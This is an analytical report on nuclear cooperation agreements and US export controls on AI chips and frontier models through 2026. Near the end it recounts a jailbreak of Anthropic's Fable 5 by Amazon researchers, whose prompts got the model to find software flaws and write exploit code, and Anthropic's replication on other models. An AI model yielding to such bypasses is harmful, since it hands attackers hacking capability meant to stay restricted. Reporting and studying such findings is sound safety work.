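Moscow was already selling enriched uranium to American allies before the Cold War ended, and the United States stopped enriching uranium commercially in 2013. American power companies also came to rely partly on Russian fuel, which American law will ban from 2028.

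### What Russia offers

A country that buys a Russian reactor can get most of what it needs from one seller. Russia lends the money, and Rosatom builds the plant, trains the staff and supplies the fuel. It will also take back used fuel from some customers so that they don't have to store it. The Soviet Union proposed to do the same for Romania in 1967.

In 2011, Belarus signed an agreement for its first nuclear plant, and Russia provided $10 billion in credit. The site, at Astravyets, is far from the country's main industries but close to the border with Lithuania, a NATO member. Russia increased its military presence at a new base nearby, supplied air defences and trained local forces to protect the plant.

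A reactor runs for 40 or 50 years, so the customer depends on the supplier long after construction ends. It owes the supplier money, needs its fuel and spare parts, and may need its engineers. The supplier can threaten to withhold the fuel, parts or engineers. But Belarus was a close Russian ally before it bought a Russian reactor, so the sale may have been as much a result of Russian influence as a cause of it.

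This dependence also gives Russia a reason to limit what it sells. The Arms Control Association points out that Rosatom prefers contracts that include fuel for a reactor's whole life. A customer with its own enrichment plant would need less Russian fuel.

### The autocratic marketplace

In 2022 political scientists described the result as an "autocratic nuclear marketplace" and gave it two causes, one international and one domestic.

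The international cause is the number of great powers. When there are two, both have strong reasons to export reactors to keep their allies and attract uncommitted states. When there is only one, it faces less pressure to compete than its weaker rivals do. Selling reactors is a safer way for those rivals to gain influence than an arms race they would lose. On this account, Russia had more reason than the United States to sell reactors after 1991.

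The domestic cause is a government's ability to keep supporting its nuclear industry. Reactor companies need cheap credit and help surviving accidents and long periods without orders. Autocratic leaders can provide both with little opposition, whereas democratic leaders have to deal with legislatures, courts and voters.

The 1970s provide the best evidence for the domestic cause. The American share of reactor exports outside the communist world fell from 86 percent in 1970–73 to 39 percent in 1978–80, even though rivalry with the Soviet Union still gave the United States strong reasons to export. Environmental lawsuits slowed construction at home, Congress abolished the industry's main supporter in government, and a 1978 law required foreign buyers to open all their nuclear plants to inspectors. American companies had 125 new domestic plants planned in 1974 and two in 1984. A government audit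 in 1980 concluded that the stricter export policy was a significant reason the United States lost contracts in Brazil and Iran, but could not determine the policy's overall effect.

Soviet exports held up better until the late 1980s. They then declined during the political opening and recovered when Russia became more authoritarian again. This fits the argument, but Russia's democratic years also followed the Chernobyl accident and coincided with an economic collapse, either of which could have ruined an export industry under any government.

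France and South Korea are harder to place in a division between democratic and authoritarian suppliers. Both are democracies, and their companies have bid against Rosatom and a Chinese state company to build Saudi Arabia's first power reactors. Their governments control their main nuclear companies, which suggests that public ownership may matter more than the type of government.

### How strict the agreements are

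American law sets nine conditions for nuclear cooperation. Partners without nuclear weapons must accept full-scope safeguards, for example, and must get American consent before enriching or reprocessing material supplied under the agreement. The strictest agreements, known as the "gold standard", also require the partner to give up enrichment and reprocessing altogether. In *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, Menton (2026) finds that only two of the 26 American agreements in force meet this standard, those with the United Arab Emirates and Taiwan. Neither negotiation was typical, because the Emirates had banned these activities by law before talks began and no other major supplier would deal with Taiwan.

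In a study published in 2022, researchers compared 104 American and Russian agreements. They scored each agreement from 0 to 100 on four kinds of proliferation risk and averaged the scores, so strict terms in one area could offset loose terms in another. They used a separate index to compare the partners' own export controls. Countries with only an American agreement averaged 730 points on this index, those with agreements with both suppliers 713, and those with only a Russian agreement 514. Russia's exclusive partners are therefore less able, on average, to stop nuclear goods from leaking abroad. Russia may not have caused this weakness, since countries with poor controls may have found it harder to reach an agreement with the United States.

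China is difficult to compare with either because it does not make the texts of its agreements readily available. It has announced at least 14 since 2010.

Vietnam is the clearest case in which competition loosened American terms. In 2014 the United States wanted a legally binding pledge from Vietnam not to enrich uranium. Japan and Russia were both willing to sell Vietnam reactors with fewer conditions, and the United States settled for a non-binding statement of intent. Since Japan is an American ally, this was not simply a contest between blocs.

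### Saudi Arabia

The United States and Saudi Arabia negotiated over nuclear cooperation for more than a decade. Washington wanted the Saudis to give up enrichment and reprocessing and to accept the Additional Protocol, which lets IAEA inspectors visit more places, including undeclared sites. The Saudis refused. In July 2026 the two governments signed an agreement without either condition.

| | United Arab Emirates | Most American agreements | Saudi Arabia |
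|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Renounced | Needs American consent for material under the agreement | Needs American consent, after a two-year joint study |
| Additional Protocol | Required | Required since the George W. Bush administration | Not required; extra inspections at sites of joint work |
| Choice of supplier | No special clause | No special clause | Partnership with "qualified suppliers" |

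If both governments approve enrichment after the study, it will be limited to 5 percent at first. A second study could lead to a limit of 20 percent. The United States would not share certain information, including centrifuge designs. The Arms Control Association's *Nonproliferation Risks of the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) warns that the extra inspections would leave out uranium mines and some research, and would not let inspectors follow up evidence of secret work elsewhere.

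Rival suppliers probably affected these terms. Saudi Arabia had asked four companies, from Russia, China, France and South Korea, to bid for its first two reactors. Other suppliers do not usually demand the same promises as the United States. In a document for Congress quoted by PBS, the Trump administration said that competitors had profited from "failed policies of inaction and indecision". The document is direct evidence of how the administration justified the deal, but the administration also had an interest in making the alternative look worse.

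Competition over reactors can explain why Washington stopped asking the Saudis to renounce enrichment, but it explains the offer of a joint study less well. Menton notes that neither Russia nor China has shown much interest in giving customers enrichment technology, and neither has supplied it to Saudi Arabia. The Saudis wanted enrichment for their own reasons, and their crown prince said in 2018 that Saudi Arabia would build a bomb if Iran did.

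The United States also asked for something in return, which press reports describe as a Saudi promise to buy from American suppliers, with details in a confidential letter. The Center on Global Energy Policy thinks such exclusivity would stop Saudi Arabia from turning to China, Russia or Pakistan, and one contributor to the Atlantic Council's *Experts react* called the deal a win over Russia and China. This resembles the outbidding that Colgan and Miller describe. But the sales are not guaranteed, because the two governments can add foreign companies to the list of qualified suppliers. President Bush's officials also promised reactor sales when they negotiated with India, and no American company has sold India a reactor since the 2008 agreement.

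According to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (3 December 2026), the agreement is expected to come into force later that month. Congress could block it only with a veto-proof majority, but the new Democratic majorities could make it harder to carry out. Trump has said that the deal depends on Saudi Arabia recognising Israel, a condition that is not in its text.

### South Korea

Fifty years after Washington stopped South Korea from buying a French reprocessing plant, it agreed to support a path towards civil enrichment and reprocessing in the country. The package, announced in November 2025, also included $350 billion of South Korean investment, lower American tariffs and support for nuclear-powered submarines. South Korea's existing nuclear agreement with the United States allowed enrichment below 20 percent if a joint commission approved. Trump dropped the long-standing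 American objection to using that clause, but the United States will not supply the technology.

*Seoul's deal with Trump now hinges on two powers in Washington* (Ji, 2026) reports that the security talks have effectively stalled since a first meeting in early June, and that South Korea's National Security Office has acknowledged that delays in the investment projects held them up. In November 2026 the South Korean arms procurement agency approved a plan to start the submarine programme in 2027 and put the first boat into service in the late 2030s, but South Korea has no fuel for it yet. *Korea's nuclear submarine project faces hurdles despite key approval* (Bahk, 2026) reports that Seoul wants a separate military agreement and considers AUKUS, the submarine partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States, a precedent.

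There is no sign that another supplier's offer produced these concessions. South Korea gained them alongside a promise of investment, at a time when North Korean weapons were making American protection less convincing. The United States also needs South Korean companies to build reactors at home and abroad, according to an American official quoted in *US official calls Korean firms' participation in nuclear expansion 'almost mandatory'* (Park, 2026), who said it had invested about $3 billion in enrichment capacity. The American effort to win back the Saudi market may therefore depend on South Korea, which was making its own bid there.

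Washington signaled that it was open to a concession to South Korea eight months before it signed the Saudi agreement. The Saudi text therefore cannot have set the precedent Brookings had warned about, in which a concession to Saudi Arabia would make it difficult to refuse South Korea.

### AUKUS

In 2021 the United States and Britain agreed to help Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines. Such help was unusual for a country without nuclear weapons, because a country can withdraw submarine fuel from ordinary safeguards while its navy is using it. Under the original plan, Australia would first buy two used American submarines and one new one. Kent (2026) reports in *U.S. Commits to Sale of 3 In-Service Virginia Nuclear Subs to Australia* that the partners changed this to three used submarines. Richard Marles, the Australian defence minister, said the change would spare Australia's navy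 from operating four classes of submarine. Ceder (2026) reports in *Pentagon announces first US submarine joining Submarine Rotational Force-West* that in October 2026 the Pentagon named the USS Colorado as the first American submarine to join a rotating force in Australia.

The AUKUS agreement replaced an Australian order for conventionally powered French submarines. The United States and Britain faced no competing offer of nuclear submarines that would have pressed them to improve their terms. Both wanted to strengthen an ally against China.

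China has responded with public criticism. China Military Online's *Is AUKUS a "scam" orchestrated by the US and the UK?* (2026) highlights the projected cost of 368 billion Australian dollars and an independent Australian inquiry that called the deal the riskiest and least scrutinised defence decision in the country's history. This is competitive shaming aimed at an American ally, and it has had no visible effect on the deal's terms. Any influence on Australian opinion would be hard to isolate, because the article's main criticisms came from Australians.

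### India's bid to join the suppliers

India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016 with American support. The group decides by consensus, and China opposed the application, arguing that members should belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The group still had 48 members in 2026, and India had not joined.

India could already buy reactors under the 2008 exception, so its 2016 bid to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group did not affect any supplier's offer. The bid is better evidence about power inside the group. In 2008 the American president apparently persuaded China's leader to let the exception through, but in 2016 the United States could not get a similar result. However, membership was also a larger request, because it would have given India a permanent vote on the rules, including a veto over any later exception for Pakistan, China's partner.

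### Whether American influence is eroding

Anderson and colleagues argue that American efforts to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons rested on material power, agreement between the two American parties, and a reputation for legitimate leadership, and that all three are weakening. On one index of the resources needed for war, the United States held more than 20 percent of the world total in the 1960s, when it persuaded West Germany not to seek a bomb. The American share fell from 15 percent in 1989 to 13 percent in 2016, while China's rose from 11 to 23 percent.

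The shift matters because a country under American pressure can look for help elsewhere. Iran sold more oil to China in 2022, under American sanctions, than it had in 2017 without them. Anderson and colleagues expect the United States to keep making nuclear bargains but to offer more in return. Their example is the Washington Declaration of April 2023, in which the United States promised South Korea closer consultation on nuclear strategy and more visible deployments. In exchange, Seoul restated promises it had already made.

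The later South Korean and Saudi deals also look like larger American concessions. But the Saudi terms fit the argument about American politics at least as well as the argument about power. Leading members of both parties had supported stricter conditions, and Marco Rubio, who recommended the agreement as secretary of state, had proposed a law requiring them when he was a senator.

Other evidence suggests the rules have outlasted much of the American lead. The Additional Protocol is in force in 144 states. Saudi Arabia, which had long relied on an outdated arrangement for countries with almost no nuclear material, negotiated a full safeguards agreement in 2024. The IAEA's board must approve even the extra inspections there before any joint nuclear work can begin. South Korea has asked the IAEA to discuss safeguards on submarine fuel before acquiring any, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA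 says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026).

Since 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group has also told its members to export enrichment technology only to countries with an Additional Protocol or, until they have one, other suitable arrangements with the IAEA. Russia and China may be withholding the technology because of this rule or because they prefer to sell fuel, and their behaviour would look the same either way. The rule will matter more if a supplier wants to break it. Brookings asks how the United States, having offered a path to an enrichment plant itself, could then dissuade Russia or China from adding one to a reactor bid. The Emirates could also reopen their agreement, which allows for revision if a neighbour gets better terms from Washington.

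### The prediction of weaker limits

Gheorghe predicted that controls would loosen and more states would acquire nuclear weapons once the United States had serious rivals again. In the marketplace argument, the world has had two great powers again since 2014, when China joined the United States. If Russia counts as a third, Gheorghe's theory predicts even weaker controls.

So far the conditions of sale have loosened, with Vietnam, South Korea and Saudi Arabia all obtaining easier terms from Washington than it had once wanted. But the number of nuclear-armed states has not risen, and North Korea is still the most recent state to have acquired a bomb.

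Twelve years is a short period for detecting a change in how often states acquire the bomb. At the rate of 1953 to 1974, about two more states would have acquired it since 2014, and the chance of seeing none would be about 11 percent. At the slower rate of 1991 to 2014, that chance would be about 61 percent. The absence of new nuclear-armed states is therefore evidence against a return to the early Cold War pace, but a smaller increase could easily have gone undetected. Weapons programmes also take years, so looser terms in 2026 could not yet have produced a bomb.

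Gheorghe's theory does predict who would loosen controls, since it holds that great powers without a working cartel will become sellers themselves. The administration's case for the Saudi deal rests on similar reasoning. The United States has never transferred enrichment technology to a country without nuclear weapons. If the agreement comes into force as expected, the joint study that could lead to the first such transfer will run until about the end of 2028.

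## 2022 to 2026: which states may buy advanced AI chips and systems

In November 2025, while the United States and Saudi Arabia were still negotiating over uranium enrichment, the US Commerce Department allowed a Saudi company, Humain, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best AI chips. It gave the same allowance to G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates. Two years earlier, the department had begun to require a licence for such sales to either country, under rules first written for China. In between, it had ranked every country as a chip customer, then abandoned the ranking before exporters had to comply with it.

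### Why the United States controls chips

AI developers need data, algorithms, engineers and computing power. Anyone can copy data and algorithms across a border in minutes, but computing power comes from physical chips, and a company training a frontier model needs tens of thousands of them. Nvidia designs most of these chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML can build the lithography machines TSMC uses to print their circuits. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes ASML as a bottleneck in the supply chain, but argues that Europe bargains poorly because it has no common semiconductor policy. American export law also covers foreign products made with American technology, so Washington can restrict chips that never enter the United States.

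Smugglers get around the controls. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington policy institute, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted chips reached China illegally in 2024. Chinese companies can also rent chips in foreign data centres without importing any.

### Controls on China, then on its neighbours and trading partners

The Commerce Department issued the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. Exporters now needed a licence to sell China any chip that passed thresholds for both processing power and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Officials said China was using such chips to modernise its armed forces, including its nuclear weapons, and to monitor its citizens. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies. The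 October rules also restricted sales of chipmaking equipment, and Japan and the Netherlands adopted similar limits on their own equipment makers in 2023.

The measure of processing power multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The threshold was 4,800. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 4,992. It also exchanges data at 600 gigabytes a second, which was the other threshold. Nvidia reduced that speed to 400 gigabytes a second, renamed the chip the A800 and sold it to China legally.

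In October 2023 the department dropped the data-speed test, so the A800 needed a licence too. It also extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries, including Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, to stop Chinese buyers from getting chips through them. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China, with a score of 2,368.

### The three groups of January 2025

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exemptions and allowances depending on the buyer's country. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025) describes a companion rule that required companies to make more checks before a sale. The framework also covered the trained parameters of the most powerful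 models when developers kept those parameters private. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives the threshold as more than 10^26 computing operations in training.

| Group | Members | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | 18 countries, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | No national limit |
| Middle group | About 150 countries, including India, Israel, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the Emirates | A national allowance for 2025 to 2027, with exceptions |
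| Countries under American arms embargoes, and Macau | China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and others | Licences normally refused |

The Biden administration wanted its rule to keep the most advanced AI development among trusted countries and close the routes by which chips reached China. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) told companies to start preparing, because these aims would continue to influence Trump's officials.

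Poland, a NATO member, was in the middle group. Its allowance was 790 million points of "total processing performance", the same measure that the department had used for China. Nvidia's H100, then a standard chip for training large models, performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 989 times 16, or 15,824. Polish buyers could therefore have imported about 49,900 H100s over three years, or about 21,900 of the newer B200, which scores 36,000.

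Each buyer could import up to 26.9 million points a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without using any of Poland's allowance. The Polish government could double the allowance by signing an agreement with Washington on security and export controls. A company that met strict security standards could apply for its own allowance, equal to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027. American cloud companies could apply for a worldwide permit that let them build data centres in Poland without using the national allowance, as long as they kept no more than 7 percent of their AI computing power in any one middle-group country.

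With all these exceptions, the rule would have affected who owned large data centres in Poland more than how many chips Poland could host. An American cloud company with a permit could have built a large data centre there more easily than a Polish company without a permit.

The ranking annoyed governments that considered themselves American allies. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top group, and the European Commission objected to the division. *The Final Countdown* (Zipp 2025) quotes a major chip maker that called the controls "misguided".

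### The withdrawal and the Gulf agreements

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. The administration argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. BIS complained in particular about "downgrading" dozens of countries "to second-tier status". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* records that BIS told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule and promised a replacement.

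The older controls stayed in place. India and Poland could still buy chips without a licence, since the 2023 rules did not cover them, but Saudi Arabia and the Emirates still needed one. On the day of the withdrawal, BIS also issued three pieces of guidance, on the use of American chips to train AI models, the diversion of chips to unauthorised buyers, and the legal risks of using advanced Chinese chips (Akin, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, 2025). The warning about Chinese chips named the Ascend series made by Huawei, China's main rival to Nvidia. China's commerce ministry condemned the warning as discriminatory.

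Trump was in Riyadh that day. Humain announced that it would buy 18,000 of Nvidia's newest chips as the first part of a much larger order. On 15 May, in Abu Dhabi, Trump and the Emirati president presented plans for an AI campus that would eventually use 5 gigawatts of electricity, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies building data centres in the country. Even if all these chips were H100s, one year's imports would have been ten times the Emirates' basic three-year allowance under the abandoned rule.

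The United Arab Emirates promised to bring its security rules closer to American ones and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it built at home. G42 had already begun removing Chinese equipment from its systems, which helped it secure a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft in April 2024.

David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, defended the agreements by arguing that Gulf states would turn to China if the United States refused them. China probably could not have met such an order in 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that June that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and would probably deliver most or all of them inside China. In May, a Malaysian deputy minister had announced a project with 3,000 Huawei chips and withdrawn the statement a day later. Sacks's argument is stronger for later years, when Huawei might have chips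 to spare and the Gulf states' software would already be written for the supplier they chose first.

Negotiations over security delayed the chips for months. The November 2025 permits required Humain and G42 to meet security and reporting conditions. If each of the 35,000 chips counts for only the B200's score, each company's permit totals 1.26 billion points, about 60 percent more than the January rule's basic allowance for a whole country.

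### Exporting complete AI systems

In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme to promote American AI abroad. Under the executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, groups of companies can propose packages that combine chips and data-centre equipment, data systems, AI models, security measures and applications for uses such as health care or farming. Each proposal must name the countries or regions it targets. If the government selects a proposal, the companies can apply for official support, including loans, loan guarantees and political risk insurance. They must still obtain any required export licences.

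Trump's officials said they wanted the programme to spread American technology and standards worldwide and to reduce other countries' reliance on AI from American adversaries. The administration's AI Action Plan, published the same day, offered the full range of American technology to countries willing to join an American "AI alliance". The plan called failure to meet foreign demand "an unforced error, causing these countries to turn to our rivals".

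Under the January rule, a country's rank had determined how much computing power it could import. The programme set no ranks or quotas, so Washington could bargain with each customer. A foreign government was therefore less certain of what it could buy than Poland would have been under the rule, though it could hope for more.

### Sales to China

The Trump administration tightened the controls on China before loosening them.

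| Date | American decision |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for Nvidia's H20 |
| July 2025 | Agrees to grant H20 licences |
| August 2025 | Arranges to take 15 percent of the revenue from these sales |
| December 2025 | Announces that it will allow sales of the more powerful H200, with 25 percent going to the government |
| January 2026 | Publishes conditions for H200 licences |

The H200 has the same processing score as the H100, nearly seven times that of the H20 and more than three times the 2023 threshold. Under the January 2026 conditions, BIS considers licence applications individually for chips that score below 21,000, which excludes the B200. A US laboratory must test the chips before shipment, the buyer must show that it will not use them for military purposes, and a company's shipments of a chip to China cannot exceed half its sales of that chip to American customers.

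Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that the aim was to sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long argued that a ban would give Huawei a protected home market. Republican and Democratic opponents replied that Chinese developers were short of computing power and that the sales would help them catch up.

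The Chinese government was wary of this dependence. In July 2025 its internet regulator questioned Nvidia about possible hidden controls in the H20. Nvidia denied that there were any, and officials later discouraged companies from buying the chip. In February 2026 Nvidia reported that it had earned no revenue from H200 sales to China yet and did not know whether China would allow the chips to be imported.

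### Pax Silica

Chips also depend on minerals, chemicals and machinery from many countries, and China showed in 2025 how much harm it could do by restricting exports of rare-earth metals. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) lists seven signatories at the launch: the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Some lists of founders add the Netherlands and the Emirates, and Digital Policy Alert's *The United States, Japan, the Republic of Korea, Singapore, the Netherlands* names both among the countries announcing the initiative.

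The signatories of the *Pax Silica Declaration* promise to work together on minerals, energy, chips, data centres and AI models, and to protect sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control". They also promise to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the whole range of AI technology. The text doesn't mention China. It gives no country a right to chips and sets no penalties for breaking a promise.

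India signed the Pax Silica declaration on 20 February 2026. At the ceremony Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who leads the initiative, said "we say no to weaponised dependency", as quoted in Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* (2026). The European Commission signed on behalf of the EU on 25 June, and by August the declaration had 25 signatories. Another 35-country statement, on AI opportunities, covered spreading access to AI and building digital infrastructure.

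*Pax Silica*, a paper from CEPA, a Washington institute that studies transatlantic relations, says most of the early members control something the supply chain needs, such as Japan's chemicals and optics or Australia's minerals. But it calls the criteria for joining unclear and the commitments vague, and doubts that an "America First" government can build a strong alliance.

The San Francisco Declaration, signed on 15 November 2026, was an attempt to make the cooperation more specific. According to the State Department release reported in Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), the signatories were the United States and nine partners: Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) counted eight partners, citing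 a Financial Times report from the day of the signing. The caption on the department's photograph of the event, published in Combs's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026), lists all ten governments.

The ten governments agreed on two kinds of asset to protect. Sensitive technologies include software, materials, knowledge and manufacturing methods as well as finished goods, if their theft or transfer could give a hostile state a military, intelligence or economic advantage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, communications, energy networks and the digital platforms that manage them. The governments also proposed five working groups, on policies that favour innovation, the use of AI in industry, supply chains, secure trade hubs, and the security of the technology.

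Five of the nine partners (India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates) had been in the middle group in January 2025. Washington first limited their chip imports, then asked them to help guard the technology. Signing did not exempt any of them from American export licensing.

The initiative's funding was also uncertain. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that in March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but the outlet could not establish how much Congress had approved or the department had spent. In August the department invited bids for a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama, with up to $50 million available, but the official listing gave the programme's total funding as $0.

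China criticised the San Francisco Declaration at once. Its foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said on 16 November that AI belonged to all humanity and that countries should not form closed, exclusive circles, according to *美国等10国签署《持久繁荣安全基础旧金山宣言》* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, argued that excluding China would raise costs and cause the signatories' own companies to lose markets.

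### What China offers

China had been making this argument to developing countries for some time. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, with more than 140 co-sponsors, on helping them build AI skills and infrastructure. That September the Chinese government promised ten training workshops by the end of 2025, mainly for developing countries.

Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, three days after Trump's order on AI exports. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and said China was willing to share its experience and products, especially with the developing world. The Chinese government wanted to base the organisation in Shanghai. Xi Jinping promoted the proposal that November at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders, including several whose countries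 also buy American chips.

China's most widely used offer has been the open-weight models published by its companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. Anyone can download and run these models, usually for free. DeepSeek's R1 drew worldwide attention in January 2025 because it came close to the best American reasoning models and its licence allowed commercial use. A user in Kenya or Brazil needs no permission from Beijing to run such a model, and can keep a downloaded copy even if relations with China deteriorate. But running the largest models still requires many advanced chips, often American ones.

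American companies have adopted these models too. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two committees in the US House of Representatives published a report on this, which The Record covered in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). Companies choose the models because they are cheap, perform well and are easy to adapt. The report's examples are Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, a tool for writing software. The chairs called the practice a security risk and warned that companies would need years to remove the models. They recommended banning the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and developing American open models to replace them.

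These examples are evidence that price and quality can win customers inside China's main rival without diplomatic effort. They provide little evidence of how much influence China gains from such customers. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers pays the developer nothing and can switch to another model, though judging by the chairs' warning, switching may be expensive once the company has built its products around one.

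### The dispute over distillation

American officials believe that Chinese models owe some of their quality to distillation of American ones, in which a developer sends a large number of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. Controls on chip exports do little to prevent distillation because it requires access only to the stronger model's answers. It also takes less computing power than reaching the same ability alone.

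On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models to build competing ones.

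Chinese officials had already answered the accusation in private talks with the Americans in July, where they defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one of several. If the American official is right, distillation accounts for much of the quality of some Chinese models that other countries download as an alternative to American technology.

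## 2026: which states may use the most capable AI models

Distillation requires only a model's answers. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted who could receive them by requiring Anthropic, an American AI developer, to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two newest models. Anthropic shut both down worldwide in response. The department dropped the requirement on 30 June, but the White House continued to influence who received new models first, and in September it asked American developers to withhold them from British government testers.

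### Testing, using and holding a model

News reports use the word "access" for different things. A government testing body, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, may receive a model before release to measure its abilities and try to break its safeguards. An ordinary customer sends questions over the internet and gets answers, while the model stays on the provider's computers. Someone who has the weights, the numbers set during training, can run the model without asking the developer.

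| | Testing | Use | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has it | Government and private evaluators | Customers and chosen partners | The developer and anyone with a copy |
| What they get | A model before release, with its safeguards | Answers to their questions | The working model |
| Whether the supplier can end it | Yes, by withholding the next model | Yes, within hours | No, once someone has a copy |
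| American decisions in 2026 | September request to withhold models from Britain, reversed by October | Licence needed for foreigners from 12 June, partly waived on 26 June, dropped on 30 June | The same licence covered sending the two models abroad |

The allied requests that the press reported in 2026 were to test and use the models. An ally whose request was granted would still have depended on an American company, and on the American government's consent, for every answer from the models.

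### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in early April but did not release it to the public. The company had found that the model could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. About 50 organisations received it through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could repair their own software before attackers had similar tools. Within two months they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

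On 2 June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the main test for choosing them was how much damage an attack on their software could do. For most partners, the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also expected other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, so the partners had limited time.

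Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* cites a Financial Times list of the countries Anthropic chose, which includes Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, all friendly to the United States. The new members reportedly also included Samsung and NATO, according to 9to5Mac (2026). Anthropic consulted the American government about the expansion but ran the programme itself.

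On the same day, President Trump signed an order that gave the government a larger part in such choices. Under *Executive Order 14409* (2026), the head of the National Security Agency decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to select those partners. The stated purposes of early access are secure innovation and the protection of critical infrastructure. The order does not mention allied governments or specify whether a foreign organisation can be a trusted partner.

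Participation was voluntary, and the order specified that its section on frontier models did not authorise compulsory licensing. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, had secured that limit, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement under a different law.

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was open to the public but passed certain requests, including those about cybersecurity and biology, to an older model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners.

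The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it cut off Americans too. Its other models stayed available. The letter named only the two new models, so its wording did not cover Mythos Preview.

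Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) criticized the letter for giving no specific details of the security concern. The company later identified the cause as a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Officials worried that such a bypass, or "jailbreak", would give the public the hacking abilities that Anthropic had reserved for its partners.

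Anthropic repeated the Amazon work on other models and reported the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit. If so, foreign users who lost Fable 5 could have got the same help from a Chinese model, and the ban did not deny them any capability that the Amazon report had exposed. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, which makes the claim easier for others to check.

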